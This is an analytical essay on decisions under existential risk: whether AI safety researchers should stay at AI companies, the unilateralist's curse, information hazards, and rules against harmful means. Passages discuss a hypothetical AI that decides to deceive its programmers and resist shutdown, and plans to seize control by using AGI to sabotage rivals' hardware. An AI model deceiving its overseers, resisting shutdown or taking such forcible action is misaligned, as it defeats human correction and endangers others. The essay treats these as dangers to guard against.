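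However, an employee can't take back work that has already helped a company build a more powerful model. And the option to resign is valuable only to people who would use it. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he would accept equity when he might have to judge whether further training was safe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the equity for now, citing donations, his family and his own freedom, and to keep the decision under review. An Anthropic employee replied that friends and a secure, prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias than equity. That is still a concern, because giving up equity wouldn't remove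 those biases.

The value of waiting for evidence depends on how likely someone is to act on it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that staying in their job is worth +100 and a 40% chance that it is worth −100, with a tenth of the effect coming in the first year. Working elsewhere is worth 30 if they leave now and 27 if they leave in a year. After a year they will see evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Staying for the year is worth about 50 if they are certain to leave when the evidence is bad, and 20 if they would stay anyway. Staying is better than leaving now if there is at least a one in three chance that they would leave on bad evidence. But if they initially see only a 40% chance that staying does good, that chance of leaving must be about 98%.

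#### What would people learn by staying?

An important part of Carlsmith's case for trying Anthropic was that he expected to learn a great deal there, but he recognised that a company could change his views by surrounding him with people who think alike. Joe Benton is an example of someone who learned inside a company and then used the experience outside. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became public, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Insiders learn more, but society can use what they learn only if they can share it.

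Some of the most important evidence is about how people would respond to a warning, rather than about the technology. In an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's post, the interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic halted development. Karnofsky declined to speak for the company, but said that if he were running an AI company, capability alone wouldn't decide it. He would halt development if there were clear signs that a very powerful AI was trying to do harm. If the signs were ambiguous, his decision would depend on whether other companies and governments would take a pause seriously as a warning, or laugh at it and carry on. No one could find that out by studying the models for longer.

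#### Which opportunity might close?

Coxon and Bengio both think that time is short. Bengio wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, before it is too late to influence the race. He is recruiting as well as advising, just as those who stay at their companies may have a financial interest in them. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) worries about losing a different opportunity. He supports working for a global pause in AI development, but wants a fallback in case it fails. Companies that take the danger seriously would use any lead over less careful rivals to do safety research with their most advanced systems, and would release superintelligence only at the last moment. He calls this plan dangerous, but can't think of a better one for a world without a pause. The plan requires the leading companies to have good safety teams when the time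 comes.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance without one, and a pause has a 20% chance of happening. Suppose also that if a group of safety researchers resigned, the chance of surviving without a pause would fall to 49%. Their resignation would have to raise the chance of a pause by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. If a pause already had a 60% chance of happening, an increase of one point would be enough. These numbers are also invented, but anyone on either side could substitute their own.

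Some evidence suggests that a resignation can affect public opinion. Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, and that company chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. Others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Some of the resignation's effect may therefore have come from people who stayed. Later resignations may also attract less attention, and attention does not guarantee a pause.

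#### Does staying help the race?

Halberstadt argues that refusing a safety job won't slow a company down, because someone equally talented who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. If so, the company loses little when an employee leaves, and the world loses only the difference between that employee's choices and the replacement's. That difference might be large for someone who decides which research to pursue, and small for someone who carries out other people's plans.

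Halberstadt also describes an argument that safety work may do harm. Companies need models to behave well before they can release them, so making today's models behave may speed the companies up without making superintelligence safer. It may also prevent a frightening accident that would persuade people to stop. The reply is that these methods may help researchers align more advanced systems, or at least let them safely use one or two more generations of AI to help with the research. Two equally replaceable employees could reach opposite conclusions about whether to stay because they disagree on this point.

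*The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that funding, status and careers draw people towards cooperating with AI companies instead of putting public pressure on them. Even if both approaches are useful, too many people may already be working on the inside, in which case the next person would do more good outside. Carlsmith had accepted that Anthropic's large share of safety researchers was a concern, but took a job there anyway because he thought it was the best place for him to do this particular work.

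Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is a clear standard for what governments should let companies build, and Carlsmith also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. But an employee can't use it to decide whether to resign, because there is some risk of catastrophe either way. A researcher has a good case for staying if they expect the race to continue, can steer research that would otherwise go badly, and would really leave if things got worse. The case for leaving is good if their work mostly helps the company release models sooner, or if they could do more for a pause from outside. Most people arguing about this have a view on which description fits, but few have evidence that would convince someone who disagrees.

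### The objection that caution excuses inaction

Advice to be cautious can favour whatever people are already doing. Suppose two people have the same beliefs, but one works at an AI company and the other has an unanswered job offer from one. Waiting means that the first stays and the second doesn't join. If caution gives them opposite advice, that advice depends on their current situation rather than on the risk. Institutions can also use caution as an excuse not to act, since they can always commission another study. And the status quo may not last. In his talk, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could have stayed on the launch pad and could coast for a long time in space, but can't hover where it is.

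Option value doesn't by itself favour inaction. In the biologists' example, waiting without learning anything was worth 14, less than the 20 they would get by publishing immediately. Anyone who wants to wait therefore has to say what they expect to find out, and when. Keeping options open can also require a lot of work. In his talk, Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A government that wants to be able to pause AI development in three years has to start now on building ways to verify a pause.

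This reply works against people who wait for no reason, but less well against those who give reasons they don't believe. Before they start waiting, people can make excuses harder by writing down what result would make them act, the date by which they expect it, and what they will do if it never arrives. The biologists might agree to publish next March unless the specialists advise against it. An employee might tell a friend outside the company which broken promise would make them resign. The employee and the job applicant can also each imagine being in the other's position. If neither would move, at least one of them is probably relying on habit.

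## When any one of several people could act alone

The two biologists may decide not to publish their method for altering a virus, only to see another laboratory publish it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several well-meaning people can start a project alone, harmful projects go ahead too often. In the paper's opening example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference and soon everybody knows about it.

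When any one of several people could act alone, one of them can cause serious harm without being selfish or unusually careless. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, which had almost no wild ones. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

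### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose N people can each start a project whose true value to everyone is V*. Nobody knows V*. Each person sees an estimate, V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If the project is harmful, so that V* is negative, a person correctly declines whenever their error is below −V*, which has probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N people decline with probability F(−V*)ᴺ. The chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

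P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

For a project with V* = −1, and errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, F(1) is 0.841. The formula then gives these results:

| People who could act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |

Each of the ten people is exactly as careful as the one person in the first row. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate in the group, which gets further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to it.

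The chance that someone goes ahead depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of people's errors in estimating it. If V* is −2, the chance that at least one of ten people goes ahead falls to 21%. But a project ten times as harmful is no less likely to go ahead if people's errors about it are also ten times as large. This is a problem for decisions about existential risk, where the stakes are enormous and estimates are very uncertain.

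The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. If bidders estimate the value of an oil field independently, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If five people must all agree to a project worth +1, each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly refusing, so the project fails 57.8% of the time. A treaty that takes effect only once every signatory ratifies it has this weakness. So does the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Those members also use their vetoes to protect national interests, a motive the model leaves out.

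### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. The principle also applies to people who could block a project alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with it.

One remedy is to pool information. If five people share their estimates and act on the average, the typical error falls from 1 to 0.45, and a project worth −1 goes ahead only 1.3% of the time. But people in this position may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the decision they face is whether to share the information at all.

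Each person can also act only on an estimate above some higher threshold, which requires no communication. Suppose the true values of projects, like the errors in people's estimates, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone who sees an estimate of +0.54 should then expect a true value of +0.27, because on average half of any estimate is error. Now suppose a second person, using the same threshold, could also start the project. The first person's choice matters only if the second declines, since otherwise the project happens anyway. But the second person's declining is evidence against the project and lowers its expected value to zero. The best threshold for two people is therefore 0.54. For four people it is about 1.

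The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since the group would then have one chance to make an error instead of five. More sensible rules are to follow an existing law or custom, or to hold a majority vote among those who could act. If a vote is impossible, people can go ahead only if they think a majority would have been in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but this rule still helps if the optimists know they are optimists.

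Bostrom and colleagues plot the payoffs for five people as curves. The figures below follow from their assumptions. The last column gives the average gain across the whole range of good and bad projects, as a share of what someone who knew every project's true value would achieve.

| Rule for five people | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead | Share of the best possible gain |
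|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one's own estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| The tallest person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 71% |
| Act alone only above 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 88% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 91% |

A vote does almost as well as having people pool all their information, although each voter reveals only a yes or a no. Every remedy sometimes stops good projects from going ahead, which almost never happens when everyone acts on their own estimate.

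*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that fully rational people would never act on their own estimates. Suppose three scientists each form an impression of whether a paper would do good, and each impression is right 75% of the time. If one has a favourable impression, and the other two would publish if theirs were favourable, their silence means that both of their impressions were unfavourable. The chance that the paper would do good is then only 25%, so the first scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever their impression, and silence is no longer evidence of what they think.

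The way out of this circle is for each person with a favourable impression to publish with some probability, which is about 15% for a group of 15 scientists. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. The essay is right that the curse is milder for people who reason this way, but even perfect reasoning is a poor substitute for talking to the other 14, since a majority vote would cut the figure to under 2%.

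### A moratorium that held and a secret that did not

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Any laboratory with the right equipment could have broken the moratorium, but it held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the work. It presumably helped that the scientists could identify most of the people who needed to agree and were giving up months of work rather than the whole field.

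Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. They believed that secrecy let a small elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

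The physicist Joseph Rotblat changed his mind about a similar secret. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. Others were probably making the same discovery and may also have decided to keep it secret. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was likely to be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His estimate was wrong in the way the model describes, but it concerned an enemy's plans, and voting with other physicists might not have corrected it.

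### When the assumptions fail

As with forecasts of existential risk, people's errors are rarely independent. If the errors of five people have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that somebody starts a project worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%. But the remedies also work less well, and a majority vote approves the project 11% of the time instead of 3%. In the comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Anything the guru dislikes then looks "unilateral", even if the other 10% have thought about it separately and all agree.

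The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The staff of *The Progressive* and the four governments disagreed about how badly secrecy damages democracy and about the danger of spreading the bomb. More information would not necessarily have settled their disagreement, and the governments had their own interests in keeping the secret. Another commenter thinks the argument applies better to effective altruists, whose similar ideas of the common good brought them together. That seems right, although people with similar ideals can still have different careers and reputations at stake.

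Finally, people who set a threshold need to know how many others could act. Someone who counted four governments in 1978, for example, would have missed the magazine. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that the threshold calculation can allow for an unknown number, but that this makes it much more complicated. They doubt that people could do even the simpler version in most real cases.

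### Experiments

Experiments suggest that people are subject to the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, while in others members of the public played economic games. People often went ahead when their own information made an action look only slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes kept them from taking an action that looked good, but the tendency to go ahead was usually stronger. The fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

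In one game from Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint, labelled with the chance that it is correct, from 51% to 100%. If all strengths of hint are equally common, someone playing alone should insist on B whenever the hint favours it. In a group of two, the best rule for everyone to follow is to insist on B only when the hint favours it and is at least 67% reliable. The threshold rises to 74% for three players and 89% for ten.

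Other research suggests that people are capable of some of this reasoning. Under a unanimity rule, any juror can block a conviction, so a vote to convict matters only if everyone else has also voted to convict. In theory, jurors who see this may vote to convict despite their own doubts, and unanimous juries could then convict more innocent people than majority juries. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, instead found that unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent people. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, individual jurors in that experiment responded to the strategic considerations, but the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well. The essay also cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. The firms had money at stake and many auctions to learn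 from, while a biologist may face a decision about a dangerous paper only once.

No one seems to have run experiments on groups deciding whether to release something really dangerous. There is also no good test of whether teaching people about the unilateralist's curse improves their decisions or only makes them less likely to act.

### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most awkward objection themselves, which is that mavericks and dissidents achieved much of what people now regard as progress against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do harm. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version adds that,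 by the same principle, Galileo should apparently have obeyed the Church.

The paper offers several replies. People may remember the unilateral actions that went well and forget the more numerous ones that went badly. The successes may also have been luck, since many gambles on new knowledge could pay off together if they all depended on whether science does good. Or people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If people still defer too much, removing the curse could make matters worse. But the paper suggests that this bias has weakened in science, where prizes and prestige now go to whoever is first.

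*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressures to conform are as strong as ever, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and promotions, and in some places prison. It lists people who did good by acting alone, among them Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule against unilateralism. That is good advice for most of life, but a list of heroes can't show how often acting alone does good, since nobody has compiled a matching list of people who did harm that way, like Thomas Austin. Some of the heroes also weren't in the situation the model describes, where people pursue the same goal with different information, since the slave-owners who opposed Tubman did not share her goal.

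This difference matters most for whistleblowers. It is more useful to ask why colleagues have stayed silent than to let more people vote, which is one reply to the Ellsberg case. The American public might well have favoured the leak, but anyone free to choose the electorate can find one that agrees with them. Suppose an employee is 80% confident that revealing a company's secret would do good, and that nine colleagues know the secret and have said nothing. If each colleague had a 50% chance of speaking out about a beneficial disclosure and a 20% chance for a harmful one, their silence should cut the employee's confidence to about 5%. But if they fear for their jobs, those chances might be only 5% and 2%. Their silence is then weak evidence, and the employee should still be about 75% confident. As a commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out, many of those who could have leaked the Pentagon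 Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed.

The principle could also strengthen groups that ought to be weak. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. If the bosses believed they served the common good and each deferred to the others, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would suffer.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet society gains from letting optimists start them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and gives three conditions: a small chance of an extreme disaster, weak regulation,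 and new technology. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which suit ordinary research but not research that could cause a pandemic. Armstrong thinks future AI would meet all three conditions.

The best answer to the objection from history is that almost all the celebrated dissenters took risks that other people could survive and learn from, so their successes are weak evidence about mistakes that nobody can correct.

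### Whether to comply in action and defy in thought

Bostrom and colleagues summarize their third remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". Gregory Lewis's two credences make a similar distinction within belief. The slogan partly addresses the worry about mavericks, since it lets people keep disagreeing. A group needs dissenters for its votes to be worth anything, because if everybody thinks alike, the votes reflect only one opinion.

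Conforming to the group's judgment is bad advice for people who are searching for something, however. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, July 2026) models a search in which one of sixteen boxes contains a prize and eight searchers each get a clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, at least one finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool the clues and all open the most likely box, they find it only 38% of the time, because they open one box between them. Opening eight different boxes at random would do better, at 50%. The best plan is to pool the clues and split the eight most likely boxes among the searchers, which succeeds 86% of the time. Even one searcher who abandons a private clue for the group's favourite lowers the group's chance by four percentage points.

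The searchers lose nothing by agreeing about which box is likeliest, but they do lose if they all open it, as the slogan's instruction to comply requires. An empty box in Nakajima's model is harmless, though. Suppose that one of the other fifteen boxes, chosen at random, contains a disaster. Searchers who follow their own clues will open it about 35% of the time, and those who all open the same box will do so about 4% of the time. Of these two methods, opening the same box is better if the disaster is more than about 1.4 times as bad as the prize is good.

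Scientists looking for a vaccine should therefore spread out over many approaches, even unpopular ones, but decide together whether to release anything that could spread. A LessWrong commenter summarized this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." But thinking can also create risks. A biologist who pursues an idea that colleagues reject may work out exactly how to make a virus more dangerous, and then has to keep the notes safe.

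### Publishing hazardous information

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Bostrom's 2011 typology includes hazards from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from general ideas that are dangerous even without details, and from drawing attention to something already public. The unilateralist's curse applies unusually well to information, since one person can release it and nobody can take it back.

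The usual example is the synthesis of horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. One team made the virus from scratch and published its method. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist in a hundred going ahead with work better left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had even a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%.

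It is harder to say whether publication did harm. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy found steps in the paper that "had never been done before", while some virologists did not consider the work a great technical advance. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such work would remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. The model assumes this kind of disagreement among informed people. The disagreement was a good reason for the team to consult more widely before publishing, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

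The biologists with the altered virus may tell themselves that somebody else will publish anyway. If that is true, their decision makes little difference, which is no reason to publish unless they could do it more safely or warn vaccine makers sooner. Their decision matters most if nobody else would publish, and they should then ask whether the others have kept quiet on purpose or have never found the method. Suppose they are 60% confident that publishing would do good, and that nine other laboratories have had the method for a year. If each laboratory would have published by now with probability 30% if publishing were beneficial and 10% if it were harmful, their silence should lower the biologists' confidence to about 14%. But if there was an even chance from the start that none of the nine had the method, and otherwise all nine did, the biologists' confidence should fall only to 53%. Finding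 out discreetly who else has the method could be more useful than another month of arguing about its uses.

The experts also need a way to consult outsiders without spreading the method. Outsiders can't vote on a method they don't know, and telling them would release it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine a world in which outsiders knew the method, and ask whether those outsiders would want it released in the real world, where most people don't know it. This is better than ignoring outsiders, but the experts may imagine people who agree with them. A few reviewers who are used to keeping secrets, have no stake in the paper and work in different fields would be a better check.

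There are also arguments about who should have a vote. If only people who have the method can vote, the vote leaves out everyone who thought the research too dangerous to begin, and so favours publication. But a laboratory that intends to publish whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, since it asks the others to accept a restraint it rejects.

Authors can let journals decide whether a paper is safe to publish. In 2003, after some people worried that two studies, one on mousepox and one on building poliovirus from scratch, could help in making biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice. But each journal can publish alone, so the unilateralist's curse can recur among journals. If ten journals each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, authors who try them all will succeed about 65% of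 the time. The same problem arises when laws differ between countries. A journal that rejects a paper as too dangerous would need some way to warn the others, preferably without sending them the paper.

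## Ruling out harmful means in advance

Suppose the two biologists have decided that publishing would do good, and only a regulator stands in the way. The regulator asks whether the altered virus spreads through the air. A false answer would get the paper out a year sooner and, by their estimate, save thousands of lives. Anyone who judges actions purely by their consequences has to consider telling that lie, and with higher stakes the same reasoning could support theft or murder. Some writers accept that high stakes could in theory justify such things, but still want people to decide beforehand not to deceive, break the law or use violence for a cause.

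### Why the verdict is evidence of a mistake

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for this in two essays from October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he speculates that people who overthrew a corrupt ruler and then enjoyed the same privileges left more descendants. If so, humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power better than those who have it, and to be corrupted once they get it. The belief would feel like a plain fact. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware. Someone who knows about the bias should treat their feeling that everyone would gain from their taking power as weak evidence that it is true.

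His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids the wording "when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people would reply that in their case it really would. The rule still rests on consequences, because it is meant to prevent the harm that results when people trust their own judgement that seizing power would help. It also depends on the direction of people's bias. Creatures who exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

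The second essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, adds a different reason, which is that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person's model leaves out. A liar, for example, has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it. Either reason can support an ethical injunction, which is a rule against doing something even when it seems right.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers, though these are invented. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the situations in which people consider a serious harm truly warrants it. People conclude that the harm is justified in 90% of the situations that warrant it and in 2% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 warrant the harm, and people recognise 90 of them. In the other 99,900, they wrongly reach the same verdict 1,998 times. The probability that a verdict in favour of harm is right is therefore

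90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%.

These people are good judges by ordinary standards, and mistake an unjustified harm for a justified one only 2% of the time. Their verdicts that a harm is justified are still unreliable, because justified harms are so rare. The table shows how the result depends on both assumptions.

| Share of situations that warrant the harm | Verdict is right, if people err in 2% of the others | Verdict is right, if people err in 0.2% of the others |
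|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 96% |

Nobody has measured these rates, and they surely differ between kinds of harm. Breaking an unjust law openly is justified much more often than murder, so a limit on lawbreaking can reasonably have more exceptions than a limit on killing.

A verdict with a 4% chance of being right might still be worth acting on if the stakes are high enough. Acting on every such verdict does more good than harm only if the average gain from a correct one is more than 22 times the average loss from a wrong one (1,998/90). A harm that kills one person when it is a mistake and saves a million when it isn't easily meets that condition. But if a mistake can also damage the cause, higher stakes raise the loss along with the gain. A regulator who discovers the biologists' lie, for example, may ignore the next warning about a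 dangerous virus, even if that warning is correct.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 gave effective altruists an example of such losses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised most of his fortune to good causes, including the prevention of existential risks, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *We must be very clear*, posted on the EA Forum the week of the collapse, declared fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable and linked to Yudkowsky's first essay. People dispute how far altruism motivated the fraud. But even someone who cared only about the donations would have had to count against it the grants that never arrived and the distrust it brought on other people's work.

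### Redoing the calculation

People who know about the bias may still fail to correct for it, because they have to estimate their own error rate and the same bias affects that estimate. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that they could act on a corrected answer, and asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" Someone in the example who thinks they err in only 0.05% of cases, instead of 2%, will conclude that their verdict has a 64% chance of being right.

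As with forecasts, a second check adds much only if it is independent. If a second person with the same error rates but different biases reached the same verdict, the probability that the verdict is right would rise from 4% to 67%. If the same person checked again and repeated nine out of ten of their mistakes, it would rise only to about 5%. Friends who share a worldview and a fear of the same catastrophe may be closer to the second case.

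Yudkowsky gives the example of a half-built AI whose programmers are still adjusting its goals. If it decides that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that its goals are faulty. He would want it to shut down automatically, without reconsidering, because an AI with faulty goals would probably decide against shutting down. He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for looser rules. This is only his impression, but it suggests a useful test, since someone correcting honest errors in their moral rules should sometimes end up with a stricter rule.

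The biologists can copy the shutdown. They could write down that they will not lie to a regulator, threaten a rival laboratory or expose anyone to the virus without consent. If either of them started arguing for an exception, they would stop work on the paper for a month and tell a named colleague outside the project. The colleague might find the argument sound, but the biologists would not have to judge it alone when they most want it to succeed.

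In the first essay, from 2008, Yudkowsky exempts a well-designed AI from the ban on harmful means because he sees no reason for an AI to inherit the human tendency to be corrupted by power. Today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's excuses, so the exemption now needs evidence that the AI lacks that tendency.

### What an emergency changes

People often justify breaking their usual rules by pointing to an emergency. In July 2022, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* about burnout among people working on AI risk, but her two tests also apply to honesty.

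Whether a sacrifice is justified in an emergency depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people understand the solution. Skipping sleep makes sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not for someone with a year. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows what extra work will achieve, so working exhausting hours may be worth it. Someone who doesn't know what would help should protect their general abilities, because those are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

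Salamon thought AI risk failed the second test. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but her advice depended more on nobody having an accurate map of how to make AI safe. Her list of resources worth building up includes integrity and well-founded trust in one another's words. A lie uses up that trust, which takes longer to recover than the energy lost in an all-night shift. Faster AI progress since 2022 has made the first test easier to pass, but has helped less with the second, as many people working on AI safety still disagree about what would help.

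A commenter on the post admitted to being drawn to emergencies because every move feels forced, which removes the discomfort of choosing. They also pointed out that calling something an emergency is a very effective way to get people to act, and had come to believe that real emergencies were much rarer than the number of alarms suggested. Both observations are reasons to expect people to see emergencies where there are none, partly because someone who enjoys having no alternative is unlikely to look hard for one.

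### The dispute over pivotal acts

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is a pivotal act, a single enormous intervention that would move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. In the usual example, the first company with a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had heard dozens of people advocate this, argued against it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022).

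The argument has two premises: AGI could cause extinction, and if the first group builds a safe one but other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware, perhaps with sabotage, tiny robots or threats. Critch accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a company will probably have other surprising technology before it has AGI and can show it to influential outsiders. They could then help regulate AI, so the company would not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

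Critch's more original point is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. The company has to hire people who are comfortable attacking others, and these hires may come to distrust their colleagues too. As staff leave, competitors learn of the plan. They fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they race harder and take more risks. A team that has a powerful technology will also feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

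Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that several states and companies could each build part of a defence, such as more secure networks and devices that shut down computers running rogue AI. He calls this a pivotal process. It would be harder to coordinate, but it would happen piecemeal and alarm people less.

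Yudkowsky argued that anything weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous AGI. His example of something strong enough was burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Replying to Critch's second essay, he asked who would control the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. He was right that spreading the work among institutions does not remove the coercion. It does mean more people have to agree before anyone uses force, which limits the unilateralist's curse but makes vetoes easier.

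Another critic, commenting on Critch's first essay, wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, people who favour pivotal acts have considered regulation but don't expect to persuade governments in time. This seems to be the main disagreement, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that planning a pivotal act lowers humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points, because of the fear and racing it causes. The plan helps only if the company is first and its AI is as safe as it believes. If success would raise the chance of survival by 30 points, the company needs about a 7% chance of success. If everyone is otherwise almost certain to die, success might add 80 points, and a 2.5% chance would be enough.

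The plan looks better the more pessimistic someone is about everybody else. But the company also has to estimate its own chance of building a safe AI, and people who already want to take control will tend to estimate it too high. A commenter also asked why a safe AI in the lead couldn't protect people by other means, such as developing vaccines or deterring attacks. If it could, the pivotal act would add much less than 80 points.

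### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. According to this approach, advanced technology will make an enormous and wonderful future possible, and extinction would be bad mainly because that future would be lost. Cremer and Kemp thought the approach rested on moral views that few people share, and that it could be used to justify exceptional and dangerous measures.

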